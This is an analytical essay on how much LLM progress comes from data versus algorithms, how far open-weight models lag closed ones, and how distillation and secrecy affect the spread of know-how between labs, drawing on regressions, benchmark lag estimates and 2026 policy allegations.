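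He accepts that algorithms contributed something. He counts reinforcement learning with checkable answers as a major advance, though one that depends heavily on its tasks, and he suspects that new designs such as DeepSeek's latent attention have begun to matter more. To test this, he suggested training old and new designs on both old and new data, and said he would bet that the data mattered more.

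Dwarkesh's experiment comes close to that proposal, and its result supports Beren's view. But Beren suggested using Qwen3's training data as the new dataset. Alibaba has not released that data, and the experimenters used filtered web text instead. They confirmed that better web text helps small models a good deal, but they did not test the specialist and machine-written data that Beren credits most. If developers choose such data to suit the tests, a multiplier based on test scores could also overstate how much the models' general capabilities have improved.

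A forum post recommending Beren's essay cited the paper by Gundlach and colleagues in support. Fogelson, who co-wrote the paper, objected that the team had never claimed that better data fills the gap between its total and the 22,000x. He added that the team measured progress by prediction error, which has no simple relation to performance on useful tasks. In his view, the findings show that many specific changes improve specific abilities and are hard to add up in the same units. The poster then added a note admitting the mistake.

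Data may have contributed more than 3x in eleven years, even though Gundlach and colleagues first explained all but about 3x of the 22,000x without it. The 22,000x is based on how well models predict Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of older text. Training on a carefully filtered set of educational pages might improve those predictions only a little and still help a great deal on an exam, so a 12.0x gain on OLMES is compatible with a small reduction in prediction error.

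Nanochat, a cheap modern copy of GPT-2, provides a rough cross-check. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with an original training cost of about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the 600x saving into 8x from data, 5x from better learning algorithms, 6x from cheaper hardware and 2.5x from more efficient use of that hardware. Data would then account for 56% of the combined gain from data and algorithms, measured on a log scale. These numbers were chosen to show that the paper's account was plausible, so their agreement with Dwarkesh's result adds little evidence for it.

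Both explanations probably hold for different periods and measures. The Transformer dominates a comparison that begins with the LSTM in 2012, but every recipe in Dwarkesh's experiment already uses a Transformer. Epoch AI's essay also points out that capabilities improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than a method whose value grows with compute does.

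### What neither study can measure

Dwarkesh used published recipes and public datasets, and Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations from published papers. Both studies therefore measure methods that any developer could already use, and neither can show how much laboratories withhold.

The data gain of 1.51x per year measures how fast public datasets improved. A company could have had a filter as good as UltraFineWeb's years before 2025. The makers of public datasets could also have learned from companies' papers or former employees, so part of the 1.51x may come from leakage. The experiment can't separate leakage from the dataset makers' own discoveries.

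The part of the 22,000x gain that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't explain doesn't give an upper limit for secret improvements. A laboratory that withheld its model's size and token count, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would be missing from both the total and the part they explained. The finding that two published changes produced most of the gains has the same weakness, since nobody outside a laboratory could have tested its unpublished changes.

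DeepMind's Gopher offers a small hint of how much private resources can help. According to the critic of Gundlach's paper, Gopher, from 2021, matched two open families of models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, using about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explains this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* replies that Gopher trained on about 20 times as much text from books, and that DeepMind might also have had better settings or other undisclosed know-how.

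The figures need checking, since the critic acknowledges that an AI model wrote most of the comment. The comparison may also overstate DeepMind's advantage. Both open model families were trained on The Pile, which did poorly on similar tests in Dwarkesh's experiment. Part of the tenfold difference could therefore come from an unsuitable public dataset, and a follower could have closed that part by choosing a better one, without learning anything from DeepMind.

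Withheld data methods may also be easier to rediscover than their secrecy suggests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Dwarkesh that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. A rival with enough compute can run the same kind of search with human researchers, but because of the secrecy it would have to spend time and money doing so, even if no single step were hard to guess.

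A laboratory could measure the value of its secrets by adding its private recipe and private dataset to Dwarkesh's grid. If models trained on its data reached a given score with a third of the compute needed with the best public data, its data advantage at that scale would be 3x. The laboratory could publish this number without revealing the text or the filter, and could repeat the comparison every year to see whether the advantage was growing. To learn about its largest models, it would have to run the comparison with far more than 10¹⁹ FLOP.

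## A regression on 809 models that separates shared from developer-specific gains

Unlike the public recipes and datasets in Dwarkesh's experiment, finished models contain their developers' private methods, so their test scores partly reflect improvements that nobody has described. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by MIT researchers Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, uses the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate gains that all developers made from gains specific to one developer. The paper finds large gains of both kinds. It is harder to work out from its numbers how much of either kind leaked, and by which route.

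### Compute, period, developer and residual

The regression fits one equation to every model i:

ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Here y_i is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Scores flatten as they approach 0% or 100%, while log-odds rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms divide up the differences between models:

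- Compute: c_i is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The estimate of β_c is 0.789, which means that ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.
- Period: δ_t is the average gain across developers since the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. The later periods are the nine months to June 2024 and the nine months to March 2025.
- Developer: ν_j is the advantage of one developer's models over those of small developers, at equal compute and in the same period. Ten developers have their own term, and the rest fall into three groups by size.
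- Residual: ε_i is whatever remains for the individual model.

### Turning an effect into a compute multiplier

The period and developer effects are in units of log-odds. The equivalent compute multiplier M is the factor of extra compute that would have raised the log-odds by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β_c · log₁₀(M), so

M = 10^(effect / β_c)

For the last period the effect is 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877, or about 7.5x. To reach the same score, a developer in the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in the last. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so this amounts to 3.5x a year, close to the rate of Ho and colleagues.

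Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which gives 10^1.78, or about 60x. The table applies the same conversion, with β_c held at 0.789, to seven of the ten named developers.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Multiplier over small developers | Range at one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 1.2x to 4.4x |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 4.8x | 2.1x to 11x |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6.2x | 3.5x to 11x |
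| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 8.7x | 1.3x to 60x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10x | 1.4x to 79x |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13x | 1.5x to 118x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60x | 47x to 78x |

Small errors in β_c change the multiplier a lot because β_c is in the exponent, and its standard error is 0.192. With the same effect, Microsoft's multiplier would be about 220x if β_c were 0.6 and 26x if it were 1.0.

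### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds, and period and developer together explain about 21%. The remaining 47% is unexplained. Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis for the ten major developers alone, and for those developers' larger and smaller models separately. Across the four samples, developer explains 14% to 34% of the variation and shared progress explains 3% to 10%.

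Compute contributed most to gains at the frontier. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Additional compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. By another calculation in the paper, compute accounts for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the team's own research group, gives the finding as 80 to 90 percent.

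Those percentages depend on the baseline from which compute is measured, and they are consistent with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, compute would account for roughly half of Llama 2's performance and four-fifths of GPT-4.5's. The breakdown of the rise in performance from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 doesn't depend on the baseline.

Below the frontier, methods matter more. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% had taken 10^23.1 FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached that threshold with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer's own advantage contributed about equally to that reduction. When small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

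Models from the same company also differ greatly. After the adjustments for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. This gap is larger than the advantage of every developer in the table except Microsoft. A rival that hired some of a company's staff would therefore gain very different amounts depending on which model they had worked on.

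Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of efficiency is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. They also think no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

### A common gain may still be an undisclosed one

The period effect rises whenever most developers improve, for whatever reason. If every company bought better training data from the same supplier without disclosing it, the period effect would grow. A published method that only a few developers could afford to use would show up mostly as a developer effect. So the 7.5x and the developer effects don't measure how much developers disclosed or withheld.

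The 7.5x also changes a good deal with the choice of models. The published coefficients give these figures for the gain between the first and last periods:

| Sample | β_c | Period effect (standard error) | Shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.789 | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5x |
| Major developers, 122 models | 0.885 | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2x |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7x |
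| The 61 with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 (0.271) | 51x |

Among the major developers, the shared gain is small enough that it could be statistical noise. The timing is also odd, because the effect in the full sample had already reached 0.702 in the middle period. If the estimate is right, developers made no further shared progress in the last nine months.

Open weights may explain part of this. The team found token counts for only 211 base models, but 770 entries on its main source, a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, are versions of those models. A model fine-tuned from a new Meta or Alibaba release keeps the efficiency of the original pretraining, but the regression apparently counts it as the work of a smaller developer. One good release could therefore raise the scores of dozens of "other" developers at once. Its pretraining gains would have spread through the weights even though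 the data recipe behind them stayed secret.

### What goes into a developer effect

Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering skill as possible sources of a company's advantage. The regression can't separate these sources from one another, or architecture from data. Microsoft's 60x could therefore include both methods it had published in full and datasets it had not released.

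Some of the apparent efficiency gain may be compute that researchers didn't count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that when a larger model helps produce a smaller model's training data, researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the compute spent on the larger one looks like a gain in efficiency. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, are obvious candidates for this effect, as is Minitron, which Nvidia made by cutting down and distilling a larger model.

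DeepSeek's low multiplier probably comes instead from an overestimate of its training compute. The paper puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6 × 671 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the right figure is about 10^24.5, or an eighteenth as much. Counting all the parameters makes such a model look less efficient than it is. Correcting the count would raise the estimate for DeepSeek considerably, and might change the order of the other companies too.

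Each developer effect is also constant over time. Suppose developers A and B each train one model per period with equal compute. A finds a method with a multiplier of 10 in the second period, and B gets it in the third. A therefore has a 10x advantage in the second period and none in the first or third. The regression would credit A with a 2.2x advantage in all three periods and estimate the shared gain at 3.2x in the second period and 10x in the third, leaving the rest in the residuals.

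This makes lasting advantages weaker evidence of slow diffusion. A company could keep a lead for years even if each of its improvements leaked within six months, provided it kept finding new ones. At 3.5x a year, a permanent six-month lead gives an advantage of about 1.9x. Much larger multipliers would need longer leads or advantages that never spread. Microsoft's 60x would correspond to a lead of more than three years over small developers. That is longer than the whole sample period, which is another reason to suspect that the 60x includes uncounted compute.

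### Guesses about closed models, and the robustness checks

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the least reliable, with standard errors nearly as large as the effects. These companies train with far more compute than the small developers in the baseline, so any error in β_c accumulates over several orders of magnitude of compute. The compute figures for leading closed models are also outside guesses from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

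The results for GPT-4.5 depend heavily on a guess about its training compute, which the paper puts at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, additional compute would have contributed about 2.1 to the rise in log-odds since Llama 2, and the puzzling loss of 1.3 in the model-specific term would shrink to 0.5. Errors in the compute estimates that vary randomly from model to model tend to make compute look less useful than it is, which lowers β_c and inflates the multipliers for everything else.

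Mertens and colleagues anticipated several objections and ran further checks:

- They tried differently shaped curves for the relation between scores and compute, and found very similar results.
- They replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth monthly trend. The developer effects hardly moved.
- They let β_c change over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the difference was not statistically significant.
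- They repeated the analysis with a mathematics test. Shared progress came to 11x and the spread within developers to 186x, with compute still the main factor at the frontier.
- They dropped the models with guessed compute, which left 793.

The checks address the shape of the curve and the timing of releases well. But they can't show whether a company's advantage came from its architecture or its data, and they don't change how idle parameters are counted.

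That count matters most in the last check. Without the guesses, the top model is DeepSeek-V3, whose log-odds are about 1.8 higher than Llama 2's. The paper attributes 1.5 of this to compute. If only active parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V3 used about four times Llama 2's compute, which would contribute roughly 0.5 at the same β_c. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the rise instead of four-fifths. The claim that scale drives the frontier may still hold for GPT-4.5, but it would then depend on a number OpenAI has not published.

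The sample also leaves out reasoning models, because the team had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Adding ten of them, including o1, left the variance shares unchanged and made frontier progress appear somewhat less dependent on compute. The data end in March 2025, so they can't show how the methods behind o1 and R1 spread afterwards.

### Whitfill's criticism of equal quality

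Mertens and colleagues at least let efficiency differ between developers, which the formula of Ho and colleagues does not. Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* why assuming equal quality can bias the estimated rate of progress.

Suppose two laboratories release equally good models in the same month. One trained on 100 billion tokens, and the other trained on 25 billion, using a filter that made each token worth four ordinary ones. A researcher who assumes that all the tokens are of equal quality would conclude that more text is worth very little, because four times as much brought no improvement. But models improved over the years as datasets grew, so the researcher would have to attribute that improvement to algorithmic progress instead.

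Whitfill adds a term ε_D for the quality that one laboratory has and others of the same year lack. If parameters and the unavoidable error are set aside, the error L follows

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · (Y − Y₀) − β · ε_D

The yearly rate of progress is β_year / β. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, a fit that ignores ε_D attributes the benefit of the methods to the text, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. If these laboratories use less text, as in the example, the errors reverse and the estimated rate is too high.

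Whitfill sees reasons why quality and dataset size could be correlated either positively or negatively. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company that is already winning with good methods has little reason to pay for more data. He simulated the effect using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

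One comparison suggests the published rate of progress is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the method fixed, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. If their low estimate were the only mistake, true progress would be about nine times slower, and the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A halving time of six years means a gain of only 12% a year, while Dwarkesh's small models gained 57% a year from public data and recipes in an experiment where the choice of compute could not bias the result. The two studies measure performance differently, but a ninefold correction looks too large. Epoch AI's essay, written by someone who worked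 on the original estimate, accepts that the criticism may be devastating but still gives a guess of about 10x a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The guess is based partly on several estimation methods that all give fast progress, but most of them use the same sort of observational data, so they could share the bias.

Laboratories differ in quality partly because disclosure is uneven. If developers published every improvement immediately, ε_D would be close to zero. Developers do publish most architectural gains, so laboratories in the same year probably differ more in how much they gain from each token than from each parameter. The suspiciously low β is in the data term, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

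Developer effects remove only part of the problem, because they absorb only constant differences between companies. A company also decides how much compute each model gets, often after small tests of how well the recipe works. The 41-fold spread in efficiency inside companies leaves plenty of room for this selection. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or looking for events that changed compute without changing methods. A delayed chip delivery to one laboratory might be such an event, if its researchers carried on as before.

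### A forecast that assumes full sharing

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 paper, examines whether developers with a fixed budget will eventually match leaders whose spending grows exponentially. For illustration, it assumes that hardware improves 1.36x a year and algorithms and data improve 2.8x a year for all developers, while the leaders also increase their spending 3x a year. The 2.8x figure comes from Ho and colleagues.

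A leader's effective compute then grows 1.36 × 2.8 × 3 = 11.4x a year, compared with 3.8x for the developer with the fixed budget. That developer's logarithmic growth rate is ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 = 0.55 of the leader's. If both start at the same level, it takes about nine years to get as far as the leader does in five.

The paper cites Mertens and colleagues when it warns about withheld innovations, but it puts no figures on the warning. How much these innovations would slow a follower depends on whether the gains spread late or never. In the table, "half" means that followers get the square root of each year's 2.8x gain.

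| Algorithmic and data gains that reach the follower | Follower's growth per year | Years to reach the leader's year-five level |
|---|---|---|
| All, at once | 3.8x | 9.1 |
| All, one year late | 3.8x after the first year | 9.9 |
| Half, the rest never | 2.3x | 14.8 |
| None | 1.36x | 39.6 |

A one-year delay in sharing gains sets the follower back about nine months, while keeping half of the gains secret permanently sets it back nearly six years. A single rate of "shared progress" can't distinguish these cases, because delayed gains and permanently secret ones both look proprietary in a sample as short as two and a half years.

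According to the paper, its long-run result holds as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely. On a bounded measure such as a percentage score, where everyone eventually gets close to the maximum, the gap eventually closes. By the paper's theorem, better hardware alone would be enough to close it, but the follower would then take almost 40 years to reach the leader's fifth. The paper describes export controls on chips as a delay where bounded measures apply. The length of that delay depends largely on how much of the leaders' progress leaks.

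## The gap between open and closed models, and the effect of distillation

In most recent tests, open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, by roughly four to eight months. The best closed models come from American companies, and most of the best open-weight ones come from Chinese companies. The gap in test results is a poor measure of how fast the leaders' methods spread to followers, because it also depends on a follower's chips, its release schedule, the choice of tests and what it has copied from the leaders' outputs. A follower that is four months behind on tests can be two months behind in its methods, or a year.

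### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day, it measured the time since the best model in the world was last not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

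"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI refits the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the refits. If the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher than the older model's, the average lag would be six months.

The estimated lag for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on this rule. K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of the 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but behind the 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November. By these central estimates, it was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty in each score is larger than the two-point gap between K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. If the two models count as level, the lag is measured from a later date and is shorter.

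The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so Epoch AI's figure of four months is probably near the low end of what the scores can support. Epoch AI gives two other reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

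Comparing open and closed models on a single day can overstate or understate the gap between them. The lag in time grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, while the gap in points jumps whenever a leading developer releases a better closed one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

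### Lags on cyber and general tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of two government bodies that run their own tests, concentrates on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

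The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests cyber skills, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treats models like students sitting many exams. Model i has an ability θ_i, question j has a difficulty δ_j, and the probability of a correct answer is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, then checks when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability. By this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched but gives no lag, so the lags below for its general tests come from release dates.

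| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
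| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in its own cyber tests, so the four-month gap doesn't depend on one institute's choice of tasks. AISI considers the network attack weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations. A model can also stall in a simulation because it plans badly over a long period, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

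Later results are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on cyber tests in October 2026, and a lag of about 7 months on a test of reading furniture assembly from photographs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

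All these figures are retrospective, since nobody can calculate a lag until a follower has caught up. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in cyber skills, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly less capable than the newest cyber-capable models. The measured lag can therefore be short even when followers have not begun to match a recent advance.

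### One equation with several unknowns

Suppose each influence on the gap is converted into months of progress at the leader's pace. The measured gap G is then roughly

G = C + K + F − H − B − D

- C is the time the follower loses by training with less compute.
- K is the time it loses because it lacks some of the leader's methods and data.
- F is how long the follower holds a finished model before release, and H is how long the leader does.
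- B is how much fitting to benchmarks flatters the follower compared with the leader.
- D is the time the follower saves through distillation.

Only K depends directly on how fast know-how leaks, and even K is not the leakage lag itself. Let T be the number of months between the leader's having a method and the follower's having it. Suppose the leader's training compute grows 3x a year and its methods improve 3x a year, so its effective compute grows 9x. These are round numbers close to the ones in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. A follower whose methods are T months old is then behind by a factor of 3^(T/12) in efficiency, and the leader makes up that factor in

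K = T × ln 3 / ln 9 = T/2 months

A follower that gets methods a year late therefore falls only six months behind, because half of the leader's progress comes from compute. By the same conversion, a follower with a third of the leader's compute falls C = 12 × ln 3 / ln 9 = 6 months behind. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Fast leakage | Slow leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Methods reach the follower after (T) | 2 months | 12 months |
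| Less compute (C) | +6 | +6 |
| Missing methods (K = T/2) | +1 | +6 |
| Follower's wait before release (F) | +1 | +1 |
| Leader's wait before release (H) | −2 | −2 |
| Fitting to benchmarks (B) | −1 | −3 |
| Distillation (D) | −1 | −4 |
| Measured gap (G) | 4 months | 4 months |

Leakage is six times slower in the right-hand column, but the measured gap is the same, so an outsider who knows only G can't tell whether leakage is fast or slow. But if the leaders found a way to stop distillation, the gap would rise to five months with fast leakage and eight with slow.

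These influences are not fully separate. For instance, a company with more compute can also run more experiments and find methods for itself. But an outsider would still have to know the terms in the equation to estimate a rate of leakage from a lag, and there is little public evidence on most of them.

The time the leading company waits before releasing a model has varied a lot. Shlegeris writes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. He thinks competition has since made companies release models soon after training and testing them. A competitor that matched GPT-4 four months after its release would have been about 11 months behind OpenAI in the models they had trained.

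Benchmark choice can shift the estimated gap by more than the whole gap Epoch AI measured. V4 Pro looked about as good as models two months older on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but only about as good as a model eight months older on the tests CAISI had committed to in advance. Two software tests show where the difference comes from. V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

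Training on problems like the public ones would produce this pattern. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, shows it too, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. PortBench may be harder for any weaker model, in which case only part of the six-month difference comes from fitting to benchmarks.

### How distillation passes on undisclosed data gains

In the form of distillation that Google researchers introduced in 2015, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to the possible answers. For each example, training minimises

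−Σ p_T(k) × log p_S(k)

where p_T(k) and p_S(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer k. If the teacher rates a photo as 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% car, the student learns that the animal is probably a dog and also that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

Customers of a closed language model normally get only its text. A follower therefore collects the model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model to predict them word by word, as if experts had written them. Toner describes this as one common way of making synthetic training data. Companies routinely and legitimately do it with their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. The American companies object when a competitor does it, because their terms of service forbid using the outputs to train rival models.

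Distillation works even for improvements that the leader has never described. Suppose a leader pays accountants to write 20,000 worked tax problems and spends months finding out which of them improve its model. A follower can send the finished model 200,000 tax questions and train on the answers. The follower never sees the accountants' work, the rejected problems or the share of tax problems in the training mix, but its model acquires much of the resulting skill. Distillation is therefore unusually important for spreading gains from better data, which seldom spread through publication. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full data recipe.

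The follower gets the product of the leader's data work without learning how to do it. It can't find out which problems helped, so it can't easily improve on the selection. Its model improves mainly in the areas its prompts covered. When the leader buys a better set of problems, the follower has to collect answers again, which it can't do if it loses access. Stealing a filter or hiring a data engineer would help the follower more in the long run, because it could then do the data work itself.

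Some of the follower's apparent efficiency also comes from compute that someone else put into the teacher model, as with Microsoft's small models in the regression on 809 models.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee, OpenAI used the memo to accuse Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take capabilities from American models. Google and Anthropic also reported distillation on their services, and Anthropic gave the most detail.

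The US government made the accusation itself on 8 September, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the advisory says the companies have taken billions of tokens from Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee claimed in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

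These accusations combine two claims. The first is that Chinese companies collected model outputs on a large scale. The evidence for this is good: three competing American companies reported it separately, three federal agencies agreed, and Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, considers the evidence strong. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the account records belong to the accusing companies, which have a commercial interest in restricting their rivals.

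The other claim is that the copied outputs explain why the followers are so close. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect. Counting tokens shows how much a company copied, but how much they helped depends on how good its model would have been without them. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their progress.

Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only cause of fast following, or even the main one. She argued that it can supply only one part of a training pipeline, so a company still needs its own design, chips, pretraining and engineers. She considers several other factors at least as important, including legitimate ones such as original research by Chinese scientists and illegitimate ones such as hacking and theft by insiders. She also acknowledged that public information does not show how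 much distillation contributes.

The September advisory came five months after her testimony, and its phrase "critical core" is hard to reconcile with her view. The two could both be partly right if the copied text is plenty for post-training but only a small fraction of a pretraining dataset, as Epoch AI estimates for MiniMax. Distillation may then be central to these companies' post-training but contribute little to their pretraining.

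The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, he called the model "somewhat distilled" and guessed that it was six months behind the leaders overall, less in post-training and more in pretraining. A shortage of chips would also hold back pretraining most, so the pattern doesn't prove that Moonshot relied on distillation.

### A crackdown that could have served as a test

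If distillation were cut off and nothing else changed, we could see how much it had contributed. In autumn 2026, the leading developers made copying harder. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October and that DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with hidden chains of thought. The article suggests that the gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to nine months, from between three and six.

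The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, which makes the effect hard to measure. Z.ai allegedly delayed its releases as a result of the tighter rules. In the equation, C rose while D fell, and both changes widen the gap. Western companies also released much better models, and the index that the article uses changed its tests. The nine-month figure is a rough press estimate, and even a precise one couldn't show which restriction had worked.

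The accusing companies could better separate the effect of distillation from that of chip shortages by blocking distillation of one skill, such as solving tax problems, and leaving another alone. The followers' progress should then slow more in the blocked skill, whereas chip shortages would affect both. The companies would have to reliably detect prompts on the blocked subject, and Toner warns that stricter detection also stops legitimate customers.

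### Whether followers' algorithms are further behind than their models

Shlegeris suspects that open-weight developers relied heavily on distillation, and he infers that the capability gap alone understates how far behind their algorithms are. In the slow-leakage example, the follower's models are four months behind and its methods are twelve months behind, and distillation hides much of the difference.

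His inference is sound if we consider only distillation, but the follower's smaller compute supply has the opposite effect. In the fast-leakage example, the follower's methods trail by only two months, because most of the four-month gap comes from having fewer chips. Shlegeris also makes this argument, doubting that AI companies have much secret know-how partly because open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. A four-month gap may therefore overstate or understate how far the follower's algorithms trail, depending on the sum of C, F, H, B and D. Nobody outside the companies knows all of these values.

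Shlegeris's argument would also apply more to some kinds of improvement than to others. Distillation can hide a weak data pipeline, because the follower's model has learned from answers that a better pipeline produced, but it does little to hide an inefficient network design, which still wastes compute in every training run. So if followers' algorithms are much further behind than their scores are, the shortfall is most likely in data.

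### How fast an existing capability gets cheaper

A related measure is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that it falls 16x to 60x a year, far above the 3x a year estimated by Ho and colleagues. The researcher grouped models by level of test performance and, for each level, fitted a line to the logarithm of training compute over time. An average slope of 1.76 powers of ten a year corresponds to a fall of about 58x (10^1.76).

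At 3x a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need more than four years to match the leader's present model. At 16x it would need 20 months, and at 60x between 13 and 14 months.

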